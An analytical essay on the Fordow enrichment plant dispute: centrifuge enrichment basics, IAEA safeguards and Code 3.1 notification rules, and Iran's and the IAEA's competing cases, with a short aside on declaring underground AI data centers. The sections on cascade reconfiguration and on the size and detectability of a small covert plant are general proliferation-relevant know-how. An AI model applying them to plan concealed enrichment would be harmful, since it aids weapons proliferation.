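# Declared underground enrichment sites: the Fordow dispute and what it implies for buried data centers

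## Enrichment plants, declarations and the question about depth

Fordow is a uranium enrichment plant that Iran built inside a mountain about 20 kilometres north of the city of Qom. Iran told the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear inspectorate, about the plant in September 2009, when construction was well advanced. Inspectors then visited it for more than fifteen years, until Israel and the United States attacked Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025. They had not returned when the IAEA submitted *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026) to its board in June 2026.

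The dispute over Fordow concerns both uranium enrichment and the plant's location inside a mountain. Iran says it built the plant underground because its main enrichment plant, at Natanz, faced threats of attack. The IAEA faulted Iran for not telling it about Fordow sooner. Western governments and Israel took Fordow's size, secrecy and depth together as evidence that Iran meant it for weapons. Assessing these positions requires knowing a little physics and more about the rules for declaring nuclear plants.

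### What a centrifuge plant does

Reactors and bombs both get their energy by splitting U-235, an isotope that makes up only about 0.7% of natural uranium. Nearly all the rest is the heavier U-238. Enrichment raises the share of U-235. Most power reactors need fuel with 3–5% U-235, according to the World Nuclear Association's *Uranium Enrichment*, while weapons-grade uranium is about 90%.

U-235 and U-238 are chemically identical, so a plant has to sort them by weight. A gas centrifuge is a hollow tube that spins uranium hexafluoride gas at very high speed. The heavier molecules concentrate near the wall, a vertical circulation carries the lighter ones to one end, and separate pipes draw off a slightly enriched stream and a slightly depleted one. *The gas centrifuge and nuclear weapons proliferation* (Wood, Glaser and Kemp, 2008) gives a modest typical separation factor of 1.2 to 1.5 per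 machine, meaning that the ratio of U-235 to U-238 in the enriched stream is 1.2 to 1.5 times the ratio in the waste. Throughput is also tiny, on the order of milligrams a second. Engineers therefore connect centrifuges in series to raise the enrichment and in parallel to raise the quantity, forming a group called a cascade.

The centrifuges that make low-enriched uranium for reactor fuel can also make highly enriched uranium (20% U-235 or more), according to the Congressional Research Service's *Iran and Nuclear Weapons Production* (2026). An operator can switch by feeding the low-enriched product back through the same machines, or by re-piping the machines into a longer, narrower cascade, which takes more time to set up but uses them more efficiently. Each centrifuge holds only a few grams of gas and empties in under an hour. Wood and colleagues conclude that a cascade built for reactor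 fuel could begin turning its own product into weapons material within days.

Most of the enrichment work is also done by the time uranium is fit for a reactor. Starting with 1,000 atoms of natural uranium, 7 of which are U-235, a plant has to remove about 800 atoms of U-238 to reach 3.5%. It has to remove another 165 to reach 20%, and only about 27 more to reach 90%. (A real plant also loses some U-235 in its waste, which this count ignores.) The effort isn't exactly proportional to the number of atoms removed, but it follows the same pattern. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, an American advocacy group, puts uranium at 20% about nine-tenths of the way to weapons-grade. That is why Iran's stock of 60% material is so alarming. The IAEA estimates that Iran had 440.9 kilograms of it in June 2025, and no other country that joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty as a state without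 nuclear weapons has produced any.

A plant for weapons can be small because a bomb needs little uranium. Habib (2007), in *Estimation of the Electromagnetic Radiation Emitted from a Small Centrifuge Plant*, considered a plant making 25 kilograms of uranium enriched to 90% a year, roughly enough for one bomb. It would need about 1,000 centrifuges of Pakistan's P-2 type, 500 square metres of floor (two tennis courts) and 200 kilowatts of electricity. Those centrifuges supply about 5,000 separative work units (the standard unit of enrichment capacity) a year, while fuelling one large power reactor takes about 110,000.

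A centrifuge hall gives off few detectable signs. Wood and colleagues put the power use of a typical centrifuge plant at 160 watts per square metre, about the same as a food-service building, against 10,000 for older gaseous-diffusion plants. Habib's figures work out at 400 for a centrifuge plant, two and a half times as much but still a small fraction of the gaseous-diffusion figure. Most of the pipes run below atmospheric pressure, so a leak draws air in and lets little gas out. The plant is also easy to put underground, because it needs only a moderate-sized tunnel and a modest power supply, and the operator can add cascades a few at a time.

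### From notice to routine inspection

The Non-Proliferation Treaty requires every member state without nuclear weapons to accept IAEA safeguards on all its nuclear material in peaceful use. Under a comprehensive safeguards agreement, the state declares this material and lets the IAEA verify the declaration. Iran's agreement, reproduced in the IAEA's *The Text of the Agreement Between Iran and the Agency* (1974), entered into force on 15 May 1974. Its stated objective is the "timely detection of diversion of significant quantities of nuclear material" to weapons or unknown purposes. If the IAEA detects diversion, it is up to other governments to stop it.

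The process for a new plant begins with notice. In a letter dated 21 September 2009, Iran announced the Fordow site as a new pilot plant for enrichment up to 5% and said that construction was under way. The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2009) records that the agency wrote back four days later to ask for details and access.

The state supplies the details, known as design information, on a standard questionnaire. Under Article 43 of Iran's agreement, this information covers the plant's purpose, capacity, layout and location, along with the flow of nuclear material and the procedures for accounting for that material. Iran sent a preliminary questionnaire for Fordow on 18 October. A state that considers some of this information too sensitive to send to the IAEA's headquarters in Vienna can ask the inspectors to read it on the state's premises instead.

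IAEA staff then examine the answers to plan their inspections. They divide the plant into "material balance areas", zones in which all uranium entering and leaving must be accounted for, and choose where to measure it and where to put seals and cameras. They can also ask the state to revise its answers. On 25 October the IAEA gave Iran comments on the Fordow questionnaire and asked for more information, and Iran submitted a revised version three days later.

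In a design information verification visit, inspectors compare the building with the paperwork. On 26 and 27 October 2009, IAEA inspectors went through every area of Fordow, photographed the cascade piping and took environmental samples, which can reveal traces of uranium. The plant had room for sixteen cascades and about 3,000 centrifuges, but no centrifuges had been installed. The inspectors confirmed that it matched Iran's design information. The IAEA told Iran that it would continue such visits at regular intervals.

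Once uranium arrives, Iran's agreement requires the government to report any change in the inventory within 30 days after the end of the month in which it occurs, and to report the balance within 30 days after each physical stocktaking. The opening stock, plus additions and minus removals, gives the stock that should be there. Subtracting what the stocktaking finds leaves the "material unaccounted for". Inspectors check the reports against the plant's records and make their own measurements. Between visits, seals and cameras preserve continuity of knowledge, an unbroken record of where the declared material is. The IAEA lost that record for the Iranian plants affected by the June 2025 attacks.

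A site counts as declared once the state has reported its existence, even if nobody has located or inspected it. Iran's list of 22 declared nuclear facilities includes an enrichment plant at Isfahan whose exact location the IAEA does not know. The agency had planned to examine the plant's design information and visit it in June 2025, but cancelled when the attacks began.

### The two versions of Code 3.1

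Iran's agreement requires design information for a new plant "as early as possible before nuclear material is introduced", and leaves the actual deadline to Code 3.1 of a companion document, the Subsidiary Arrangements. Code 3.1 has two versions. The IAEA quotes the original in its 2026 report on Iran, and the modified text appears in the agency's template, *Subsidiary Arrangement to the Agreement* (2017).

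| | Original Code 3.1 | Modified Code 3.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Event that triggers the duty | The scheduled first arrival of nuclear material at the plant | The decision to build the plant or to authorise building it, whichever comes first |
| When design information is due | "Normally not later than 180 days before" that arrival | Preliminary information "as soon as the decision to construct or to authorize construction has been taken" |
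| Further stages | None | More information as the design develops; a completed questionnaire at least 180 days before construction starts; another, on the plant as built, at least 180 days before nuclear material arrives |

The modified rule keeps the old deadline and adds several earlier ones. Suppose a government approves a plant in January of year 1, breaks ground a year later and expects its first uranium in January of year 6. The IAEA hears of the plant in January of year 1 under the modified rule, but may hear nothing until July of year 5 under the original. By then the tunnels, wiring and centrifuges could be in place.

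In its November 2009 report, the IAEA gave two reasons why those four and a half years matter to it. Late notice leaves it less time to plan safeguards for the plant and weakens its confidence that the state is not building others. Which version applies also determines whether silence about a half-built plant is concealment, since a state conceals a site only if it withholds something the inspecting body is entitled to know. Iran and the IAEA disagree about which version bound Iran when it was building Fordow.

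### What the Additional Protocol adds

Both versions of Code 3.1 and most of a comprehensive safeguards agreement depend on what the state declares. Inspectors on routine visits in Iran may go only to agreed "strategic points" in declared plants. To look elsewhere, the IAEA can seek a special inspection, but it must first consult Iran and then get its agreement on access. The IAEA's board can, however, call on Iran to act if it judges the matter essential and urgent.

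The Additional Protocol, whose model text the IAEA's board approved in May 1997, requires states to provide more information and gives inspectors access to more places. This includes "complementary access" to sites and other locations beyond the routine ones, so that inspectors can look for undeclared activities as well as check declared ones. In 2009, for example, Iran stated that it was doing no research on reprocessing, the extraction of plutonium from used reactor fuel. Without the protocol, the IAEA could confirm this only at the two Tehran facilities it was monitoring.

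Iran signed its Additional Protocol in December 2003 but never brought it into force. It applied the terms provisionally until February 2006, and again for a period ending in February 2021. The IAEA says it cannot give credible assurance that Iran has no undeclared nuclear material or activities until Iran applies the terms again. This is a weaker claim than saying that such material or activities exist, and people quoting the agency often overlook the difference.

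### Hidden, hard to see, hard to destroy

Before September 2009 Fordow was undeclared, underground and hardened, and people arguing about it tend to confuse these three separate properties. A site is hidden if the state has not declared it, hard for satellites to see if it is underground, and hard to destroy if its builders hardened it by burial, reinforcement or both.

An enrichment site can be undeclared, hard to see from above, or hard to destroy, and it can have any one of these properties without the other two. If a government installed 1,000 centrifuges in a rented warehouse on an industrial estate and told nobody, the site would be undeclared, but any satellite could photograph the roof and one ordinary bomb would wreck the building. Centrifuges in a shallow basement under the car park of a declared research centre would be hard to see from above, but the IAEA would have the floor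 plan, inspectors would visit every month, and only a thin slab would protect the machines. A concrete hall with walls several metres thick, standing in open desert and declared on the day the government approved the project, would be hard to destroy but neither secret nor hard to see.

A small centrifuge plant can be hard to find above ground, which weakens the case for treating depth as a sign of secrecy. Wood and colleagues judge that satellite imagery alone could not identify a covert plant in a building of 500 square metres, because it would look like any other industrial building. Burying the plant does little more to hide it. Habib estimated that a sensor could pick up the magnetic field of 1,000 unshielded centrifuge motors from one or two kilometres away. A 10-millimetre aluminium casing around each motor cuts that range to 150 metres at best, whereas wet soil has no significant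 effect until the plant is 30 to 40 metres down. Tunnelling can also be visible in satellite images. In October 2009 the IAEA told Iran that it had commercial images indicating construction at the Fordow site between 2002 and 2004 and again from 2006. A state that wanted only to hide a small plant might do better with a warehouse, although a warehouse would not protect it from bombs.

A similar question arises for artificial intelligence (AI). Some proposals for international agreements to limit AI would require states to declare their large data centers, which house the specialised chips for training and running AI models, so that other parties could check how that computing capacity ("compute") is used. Some of those data centers may be built underground. The drafters of such an agreement would have to decide whether an underground data center counts as concealed even if the state has declared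 it.

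## Iran's case: a plant buried because Natanz was threatened

Iran gave its reason for burying Fordow in the letter that announced the plant to the IAEA on 21 September 2009. According to the IAEA, which quoted the letter that November, Iran claimed a "sovereign right of safeguarding … sensitive nuclear facilities" by means that included "passive defense systems". Passive defence is Iran's term for protecting sites by burial, dispersal and duplication rather than with weapons.

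Iran gave a fuller explanation on 28 October, the day after inspectors finished their first visit. It wrote that it had decided to set up "contingency centers" for various organisations because threats of military attack were growing, and that Natanz was among the threatened targets. The Atomic Energy Organization of Iran (AEOI), which runs the nuclear programme, had therefore asked a separate Passive Defence Organization for one of these centers to use as a "contingency enrichment plant", so that enrichment would continue if there were an attack. By this account, the AEOI received the Fordow site in the second half of 2007, started building then, and expected to begin operating in 2011.

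Ali Akbar Salehi, the head of the AEOI, had already told reporters on 29 September that Iran deliberately chose a site at the foot of a mountain, next to a Revolutionary Guard ammunition depot, according to the Associated Press story carried by Trend, *Iran put nuclear site near base in case of attack* (2009). He said the mountain would protect the plant from air attack, and the military site would save Iran the cost of another air-defence system. PBS NewsHour's *Iran Defends ‘Rights’ to Nuclear Program* (2009) reports that he called Fordow a "contingency plant".

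Fordow was big enough to serve as a backup for Natanz. Its planned 3,000 or so centrifuges equaled about three-quarters of the 3,936 that Natanz was running in early November 2009, though only 6% of the 50,000 that Iran planned for Natanz.

Put as premises and a conclusion, Iran's argument runs as follows:

1. Iran may enrich uranium for peaceful purposes under IAEA safeguards.
2. Natanz faced a real threat of attack.
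3. A mountain protects a plant from bombs without hiding it from inspectors.
4. Iran reported Fordow before any nuclear material entered it.
5. So Fordow was a protected plant, not a concealed one.

Iran's right to enrich was already in dispute. Iran bases this right on the Non-Proliferation Treaty, but from 2006 the UN Security Council passed resolutions requiring it to suspend enrichment. Iran replied that the resolutions were illegal and did not bind it, and repeated this in a note printed in the IAEA's *Comunicación de fecha 1 de marzo de 2010* (2010). If the resolutions did bind Iran, it broke them by starting any new enrichment plant in 2007, whether buried or above ground.

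Iran's claim about timing is better supported. Iran says it gave notice 18 months before nuclear material was due at Fordow, which implies a date of about March 2011. Under the original Code 3.1, which Iran says was the rule in force, notice was due around September 2010, so Iran was a year early by its own reading. The inspectors' samples from October 2009 contained a few particles of depleted uranium, from two tanks that Iran said it had brought from Natanz. The IAEA reported in May 2010 that none of the samples analysed by then had shown enriched uranium.

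### The threat by 2007

In the passages of Iran's letters that the IAEA quotes, Iran does not identify a specific threat, who made it or when. Iran still had good reason to fear an attack. Israel had bombed an Iraqi nuclear research centre in 1981, and the Security Council condemned the attack in resolution 487, which Iran cites in a later letter circulated by the IAEA. By 2004 people were openly asking Israeli commanders about Iran. Cordesman (2009) recalls in *The Iran Attack Plan* that Dan Halutz, then the army's deputy chief of staff, was asked how far Israel would go to stop the Iranian programme. In 2007 Israeli aircraft destroyed a site in Syria where inspectors later found uranium particles, according to World Nuclear News' *Safeguards frustration*.

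Iran's case doesn't depend on a specific threat against Natanz in mid-2007, and none of this shows one. A government with a single large enrichment plant, in a region where another state has a record of bombing nuclear sites, has reason enough to want a second plant that is harder to destroy. Although Natanz was itself partly underground, a second site would still help because an attacker would have to destroy both.

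There is also evidence that Iran did not invent this explanation later. In August 2007, Gholam Reza Jalali, chairman of the Passive Defence Organization, told an Iranian news agency that the passive defence plan covered a nuclear installation under IAEA monitoring. He said this two years before anyone outside Iran publicly mentioned an enrichment plant at Fordow, and in the same half-year to which Iran dates the plant. The journalist Gareth Porter reports the statement in Global Issues' *Iran Uses Fear of Covert Nuclear Sites to Deter Attack* (2010), an article sympathetic to Iran's account.

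Porter also reports a second statement, which is less helpful to Iran. On television that September, Jalali said the strategy would "conceal and protect the country's important and sensitive facilities". The third premise, that a mountain protects without hiding, depends on separating protection from concealment, but the official in charge of the policy had described them together. He may have meant concealment only from bombers, and inspectors already visited the installation he had mentioned in August. Passive defence can evidently coexist with inspection, but it does not guarantee it, and Iran told the inspectors nothing about Fordow for two years.

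Porter goes further than Iran did and argues that Iran wanted Western intelligence to see Fordow. An exile group, the National Council of Resistance of Iran, had publicly named a tunnel complex near Qom in December 2005, and American and European officials confirmed that systematic satellite surveillance of the site began in 2006. Iran then moved an anti-aircraft battery to the foot of the mountain. Porter thinks Iran meant it to be seen by satellite, as part of a plan to leave American and Israeli planners unsure how many such sites there were. The battery is weak evidence for that, because Salehi's explanation, that the military was defending its own base, also accounts for it. Still, Iran had good reason to assume after December 2005 that foreign governments were watching these tunnels.

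### When construction began

The date when Iran decided to build Fordow matters because, on 29 March 2007, Iran told the IAEA by letter that it was suspending Modified Code 3.1, which requires a state to give notice as soon as it decides to build a nuclear facility. Iran accepts that the rule bound it until then, so if it decided in 2006, it broke the rule by not telling the IAEA. If it decided in the second half of 2007, the case against it depends on whether a state can suspend the rule on its own. The IAEA says it cannot.

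Iranian accounts differ on when work at the site began. The letter of 28 October 2009 puts the allocation of the site and the start of building in the second half of 2007. Salehi had said a month earlier that his agency took over a military ammunition dump in 2008 to begin the work, according to Global Issues' *New Doubt Cast on U.S. Claim Qom Plant is Illicit* (2009). An unnamed Iranian political source, in a statement of 2 October 2009 reproduced in Iran Watch's *Statement on Fardoo Nuclear Facility* (2009), put the start "around one year ago". All three dates fall after March 2007, so Iran's legal position is the same under each of them, but the discrepancy gives some reason to doubt Iran's account. The same political source said that no machinery or equipment had reached the site. Less than four weeks later, inspectors found centrifuge mounting pads, pipework, electrical cabinets, chemical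 traps and cold traps in place but not yet connected.

The IAEA contrasted Iran's dates with satellite images that pointed to construction in 2002–2004 and from 2006. Several member states had also given the agency detailed information on the plant's design and alleged that design work began in 2006. The design information matched what inspectors later saw, which suggests that the states had a good source on the layout but doesn't confirm the date they gave.

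Iran replied that the tunnels came before the enrichment plant. In a letter of 2 December 2009, quoted by the IAEA, it described the location as originally "a general area for passive defence contingency shelters for various utilizations", from which it selected the site for enrichment in the second half of 2007. On this account, earlier digging at Fordow is not evidence of an early decision to enrich there.

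An independent analyst reached a similar view of the early work. Brannan (2009), in *Qom Gas Centrifuge Uranium Enrichment Site in Iran May Have Been Re-purposed*, compared commercial images for the Institute for Science and International Security, a Washington think tank. A June 2004 image shows two covered tunnel entrances and a heap of excavated earth. Little had changed by March 2005, but by January 2009 there was far more construction and digging. Brannan concluded that the site was probably a military tunnel, one of many in Iran, and that the AEOI took it over for centrifuges some time after March 2005. With more images, he later narrowed the start of the new construction to between mid-2006 and mid-2007. That range includes March 2007 and ends just before Iran's date, so it does not settle the legal question.

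Iran also offered inspectors a physical argument, based on the size of the cascades. Crail's *IAEA Rebukes Iran Over Secret Facility* cites a diplomat familiar with the investigation on this point. Cascades at Natanz have 164 centrifuges each, while Fordow's 3,000 centrifuges in sixteen cascades come to about 190 each. Iranian officials said they had changed the number to fit the space available, and that this showed the tunnels had not been designed for enrichment. The inference is reasonable if the size of the hall did determine the size of the cascades. But engineers who planned an enrichment hall from the start could also have chosen cascades of 190, and only the original drawings would show whether the hall or the cascade size came first.

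Satellite images can show when a tunnel entrance appeared or an excavation was roofed, and roughly how large the digging was. They can't show what the builders intended to put inside or when the government decided to build an enrichment plant there, and the reporting obligation under Modified Code 3.1 depends on the date of that decision. Iran Watch's *Clandestine Uranium Enrichment Site Exposed* (2009) treats the work of 2002–2004 and the work from 2006 as a single construction project that stopped and resumed. The images are equally consistent with that account and with a general-purpose shelter that was later reassigned to enrichment.

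American officials ran into the same difficulty. At a briefing on 25 September 2009, one of them said that Iran had begun the plant before its letter of March 2007, but declined three times to say when. He also conceded that a facility at a very early stage "could have multiple uses". According to Common Dreams (2009), the briefing put the first sight of construction consistent with enrichment only in early 2009. (The Institute for Science and International Security later changed its view of the site's origins. From documents in an Iranian archive it concluded that construction began as early as 2002, as part of a weapons programme, a claim reported in the Jerusalem Post's *Secret Mossad files show underground Iran nuke facility older than admitted*.)

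### The drawings and the designers

The IAEA asked Iran for evidence that could settle when it had decided to build Fordow. In autumn 2009 it requested access to the project manager, the people responsible for the design, and original documents such as engineering drawings. In December it again asked Iran to confirm the date of the decision, and to give access to the companies that had designed and built the plant. It repeated its request for access to the documents and companies in January 2010.

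Iran provided none of this. In February 2010 it referred the IAEA to its earlier answers and added that "the Agency is not mandated to raise any question beyond the Safeguards Agreement". In June Iran's ambassador to the IAEA, Ali Asghar Soltanieh, explained the legal reasoning in a letter reproduced in the IAEA's *Comunicación de fecha 8 de junio de 2010* (2010). He argued that Iran had met its obligation by supplying the design information listed in Article 43 of the agreement. He said that questions about the chronology of the design and construction, or about the plant's original purpose, fell outside the agreement, and that neither the agreement nor its Subsidiary Arrangements mentioned access to contractors.

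Soltanieh was right that Article 43 does not require a state to provide a plant's history. But if Modified Code 3.1 applied, Iran had to report the plant once it decided to build it, and the IAEA could not check whether Iran had reported on time unless it could ask when that decision was made. The IAEA answered that its questions did not go beyond the agreement and that it needed the information to verify Iran's account.

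Iran's refusal to show the drawings doesn't prove that they dated from 2006, because a country expecting an air raid has an obvious reason not to hand over plans of its bomb-resistant plant. But Iran did not give that reason, and its safeguards agreement already allows inspectors to read sensitive design information on the state's premises. If drawings from late 2007 existed, Iran could easily have supported its account by showing them to inspectors in Tehran.

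### Two years of silence

Even by Iran's own dates, about two years passed between its choice of Fordow and its letter announcing the site. The threat to Natanz explains why Iran would build inside a mountain, but the threat alone does not explain why Iran did not tell the IAEA, since the rock would protect the plant equally well if inspectors knew about it. Iran did tell the IAEA about another underground project in August 2009, a month before it announced Fordow. It said it would put a laboratory underground at its uranium conversion plant in Isfahan, and later explained that this was "to meet security measures". But disclosing a laboratory at a plant that inspectors already visited revealed much less than disclosing Fordow would have.

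Iran's official explanation for its silence about Fordow from 2007 to 2009 was that the rules did not yet require notice. A better explanation is that disclosure would have defeated the protection. The closest Iran came to this argument in 2010 was an explanatory note reproduced in the IAEA's *Comunicación de fecha 10 de junio de 2010* (2010). In it, Iran complained that the IAEA's reports gave details such as the number of centrifuges and their output, that the latest report had leaked to the press before it was distributed, and that this endangered its nuclear sites. (Iran's foreign minister has renewed the complaint since the 2025 strikes.) The note concerns plants that Iran had already declared, so using it to explain the earlier silence means making an argument for Iran that Iran did not make there.

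The argument has some force for the construction period. Brannan's image from January 2009 shows fresh excavation that was covered by late September. Until then, the mountain offered that part of the site little protection, and an attacker could have learned from a declaration where to aim and how long he had before it was covered. Secrecy also hid the plant's purpose. Foreign governments were watching the tunnels from 2006, but American analysts were not confident that they were looking at an enrichment plant until spring 2009, according to Global Issues. Declaring Fordow would have singled it out from the hundreds of similar tunnels that Brannan said the Iranian military had.

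But this answer undermines another part of Iran's case. If Fordow needed secrecy to survive, Iran was hiding it, and the third premise fails for as long as the secrecy lasted. The answer also fits badly with what Iranians said the plant was for. According to an AFP report carried by Solar Daily, *US military could strike Iran, but at what cost?*, Salehi told reporters that it was meant "to show our determination" not to stop the nuclear programme, but Iran couldn't show this to an adversary who didn't know about the plant. A few days after Iran announced the plant, the newspaper *Kayhan*, which was close to Iran's president, claimed that the announcement had helped to foil plans for a strike. If so, disclosure offered some protection, and Iran could have disclosed the plant two years sooner.

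At most, then, the danger of attack might justify delaying notice until the roof was on, or giving confidential notice without the sensitive details. Iran proposed neither to the IAEA. It decided alone how long to wait, and during that time inspectors had no way to tell from its behaviour whether it was protecting a fuel plant or hiding a weapons plant.

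## The IAEA's case: the fault was late notice, not depth

The IAEA found that Iran had reported Fordow too late, without trying to settle whether the site was a protected fuel plant or a hidden weapons plant. In the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement and relevant provisions of Security Council* (2009), issued on 16 November, Director General Mohamed ElBaradei tested Iran's account of the timing against Modified Code 3.1. Even if Iran decided to build the plant only in the second half of 2007, he wrote, its failure to notify the agency until September 2009 was "inconsistent with its obligations under the Subsidiary Arrangements". The finding therefore doesn't depend on the satellite images or on the allegation that design work began in 2006, since an earlier decision would only make the delay longer.

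ElBaradei did not fault Iran anywhere in the report for building inside a mountain. He quoted Iran's passive-defence explanation twice without disputing that a state may protect a plant this way. The IAEA asked for the layout, equipment list and installation schedule for the underground laboratory planned at Isfahan, and did not object to its location.

The point is clearer in the same report's account of a nuclear power reactor at Darkhovin, which Iranian officials had publicly announced. The IAEA asked for the reactor's preliminary design information in December 2007, and Iran sent it on 22 September 2009, the day after its letter about Fordow. Construction was not due to start until 2011, and the report mentions no plan to put the reactor underground. ElBaradei still found the delay inconsistent with Iran's obligations, in almost the same words he used for Fordow, so a plant could receive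 this finding without being buried or secret.

Iran's safeguards agreement has no rule against building underground, so the IAEA could not report Fordow's depth as a breach, but that does not mean it approved of the location. The IAEA told Iran that it still had questions about Fordow's purpose and how it fitted into the nuclear programme, and ElBaradei wrote that Iran's explanation needed "further clarification".

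### Why one late notice casts doubt on other sites

ElBaradei's other complaint was about lost confidence that Iran had no more undeclared plants. When a state reports nothing new under the modified rule, inspectors can infer that it has not decided to build anything beyond the plants on its list, whereas they can infer much less under the original rule. After Fordow, the IAEA could hardly treat the absence of other notices as evidence that there were no other plants.

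Iran told the IAEA that it had no other undeclared nuclear facilities under construction or in operation, and that it would report future ones "according to Iran's obligations to the Agency", which Iran took to mean under the original rule. The statement also left out plants that Iran had decided on but not yet started, so on 6 November the IAEA asked Iran to confirm that it had not decided to build any other undeclared facility.

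ElBaradei first wrote that Iran's "declaration of the new facility" had reduced confidence. Taken literally, this means that declaring the plant at all was the fault. Ten days later, in *Introductory Statement by IAEA Director General Mohamed Elbaradei* (Elbaradei, 2009), he blamed the "late declaration" instead when speaking to the IAEA's Board of Governors. The second wording is better because a government would have little reason to declare anything if it expected a declaration to harm it as much as discovery.

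### Whether Iran could drop the rule by itself

The finding holds only if Modified Code 3.1 still bound Iran after March 2007. The IAEA's board adopted the modified rule in 1992, and Iran accepted it in a letter of 26 February 2003, shortly after the discovery of its first secret enrichment plant, at Natanz. On 24 March 2007 the UN Security Council imposed further sanctions on Iran in resolution 1747. The next day an Iranian government spokesman announced on state television that the cabinet had decided to suspend the rule because of this "illegal resolution", according to World Nuclear News' *Iran defiant as UN imposes further sanctions*.

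Iran's letter to the IAEA four days later gave a different reason. The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement and Relevant Provisions of Security Council* (2007) quotes it as saying that Iran had "suspended" a rule "accepted in 2003, but not yet ratified by the parliament", and would "revert" to the 1976 version. The two reasons are compatible. If the rule never took legal effect, Iran could drop it at any time, and the sanctions explain why it chose that week. But anger at the Security Council would not by itself release Iran from an arrangement with the IAEA, so the legal argument rests on ratification. Iran's Permanent Mission to the IAEA later said in *Communication Dated 5 March 2014 Received from the Permanent Mission* (2014) that Iran had applied the modified rule voluntarily and stopped because of the resolutions.

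The IAEA asked Iran on 30 March 2007 to reconsider, and gave its legal answer that May. It said that Article 39 of Iran's safeguards agreement prevents either party from modifying an agreed subsidiary arrangement alone, and that the agreement has no mechanism for suspending one. Other states' safeguards agreements contain nearly identical clauses. *Acton vs Joyner* (Persbo 2010) quotes the model wording, which provides for changing the arrangements "by agreement between the Agency and the State without amendment of the Agreement".

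That wording counts heavily against the ratification argument. Under Article 24 of Iran's agreement, an amendment to the agreement itself enters into force the same way the agreement did, after Iran has completed its own constitutional procedures. Article 39 exists so that the parties can change the detailed arrangements without repeating that process. Persbo, an international lawyer, reads it the same way.

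In *Iran Violated International Obligations on Qom Facility* (2009), Acton, a non-proliferation analyst at the American think tank Carnegie Endowment, says that Iran could not object that its parliament had not ratified a change to the arrangements, because parliament had never ratified the original ones either. But the Iranian political source who defended Fordow in October 2009 says that parliament did ratify the original arrangements, in 1976. Neither man cites a parliamentary record.

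Acton's other point holds despite that disagreement. He says that as Natanz grew, Iran repeatedly accepted changes to its subsidiary arrangements without asking parliament. Iran agreed to tighter inspections at Natanz, which added unannounced visits, on 22 March 2007, according to the IAEA's May 2007 report. A week later, Iran wrote that an unratified change could not bind it. Acton also corrects the common belief that the modified rule is part of the Additional Protocol. Iran accepted the rule at the same time as it announced that it would apply the protocol, but the two are separate, so Iran's freedom not to ratify the protocol doesn't extend to the rule.

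Iran could make two other arguments. One appears on the blog of Mercille (2009), which distinguishes modifying an arrangement from withdrawing from it. The argument goes that the safeguards agreement forbids a state to modify an arrangement alone but doesn't mention withdrawal, and that the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties allows a state to withdraw from part of a treaty if that part is separable, was not essential to the other side's consent, and can be dropped without making the rest unjust. This doesn't work well, because those three conditions determine when a state that already has a ground for withdrawal may use it against a single clause. They don't supply the ground. Iran was also keeping its subsidiary arrangements and wanted to replace the 2003 text of one rule with the 1976 text, which is hard to describe as anything except a modification.

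Dan Joyner, an international lawyer, makes the more serious argument in a reply to Acton, which Persbo summarises. Joyner concludes that subsidiary arrangements may have a "non-binding legal character", in which case Iran broke no legal duty by ignoring one. Persbo leans the other way because the safeguards agreement refers to the arrangements throughout, provides for their entry into force, and would mean little without them. He nonetheless calls it "debatable" whether Iran kept its agreement with the IAEA, and Joyner accepts that his reading would have worrying consequences for the safeguards system.

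On Joyner's reading, the subsidiary arrangements don't bind, so Iran would also lose the original 180-day deadline it relied on. The agreement itself would still require Iran to supply design information early, and Iran could obviously have supplied some of it before September 2009. To defend its timing, Iran would have to rely on the IAEA's long acceptance of 180 days as early enough.

The IAEA has the stronger case, but no court has confirmed its view. Article 22 of the agreement lets either side send a dispute about interpretation to three arbitrators, whose decision binds both. Neither side appears to have requested arbitration over Code 3.1.

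### The same letter under each rule

The legal question matters because Iran's letter was on time under one version of the rule and late under the other. Iran gave no exact dates for its decision or for the planned start of operation, so the dates below are ranges. The right-hand column assumes that uranium would arrive in the year the plant was due to start up.

| | Modified Code 3.1 | Original Code 3.1 |
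|---|---|---|
| Event that sets the deadline | Decision to build: July to December 2007 | First uranium: January to December 2011 |
| Notice due | July to December 2007 | July 2010 to July 2011 |
| Iran's letter of 21 September 2009 | 21 to 27 months late | 9 to 21 months early |

Iran's letters about Fordow and Darkhovin said it was giving early notice out of a desire to cooperate, and denied that it had any legal duty to do so. Under the modified rule, however, Iran had also missed later deadlines for fuller design information. If Iran had met them, the IAEA would have been examining drawings during a period when it actually did not know the project existed.

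### The Board of Governors' vote

The IAEA's 35-member Board of Governors took up the report on 27 November 2009 and passed its first resolution on Iran in nearly four years. Ban (2009), in *Letter dated 7 December 2009 from the Secretary-General*, reproduces the text. The board urged Iran to:

- suspend construction at Fordow immediately;
- apply Modified Code 3.1, and implement and ratify the Additional Protocol;
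- clarify the plant's purpose and the chronology of its design and construction;
- confirm that it had not decided to build any other undeclared nuclear facility;
- give the IAEA the access and information it had asked for on other unresolved issues.

The resolution does not mention the mountain or that the plant is underground. The board demanded that Iran stop construction because Iran had built the plant "in breach of its obligation to suspend all enrichment related activities", an obligation imposed by the Security Council. The same reasoning would have applied to a new enrichment plant in an open field. The board did not ask Iran to move the plant or to build the next one above ground.

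According to Crail, 25 members voted in favour, including China and Russia, which had been reluctant to punish Iran further. Cuba, Malaysia and Venezuela voted against. Afghanistan, Brazil, Egypt, Pakistan, South Africa and Turkey abstained, and Azerbaijan was absent. Soltanieh responded that Iran would end voluntary cooperation that went beyond its commitments.

### Why this was not a finding of non-compliance

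The board repeated ElBaradei's phrase "inconsistent with its obligations" and did not use the term "non-compliance" for Fordow. The difference matters because Article XII.C of the IAEA's founding statute says that the board "shall report the non-compliance" to all member states, the Security Council and the General Assembly.

The IAEA's legal adviser had addressed this in March 2009, six months before Fordow was announced, when the board asked about Darkhovin and a heavy-water reactor under construction at Arak. In the IAEA's *Statement by the Legal Adviser* (2009), he agreed that Iran could not suspend the modified rule alone and that withholding early design information was inconsistent with its subsidiary arrangements. But he noted that the agreement itself required this information only "as early as possible", and that the IAEA had accepted the 180-day rule as satisfying that requirement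 for some 22 years. He therefore found it "difficult to conclude" that following the old rule in itself breached the safeguards agreement.

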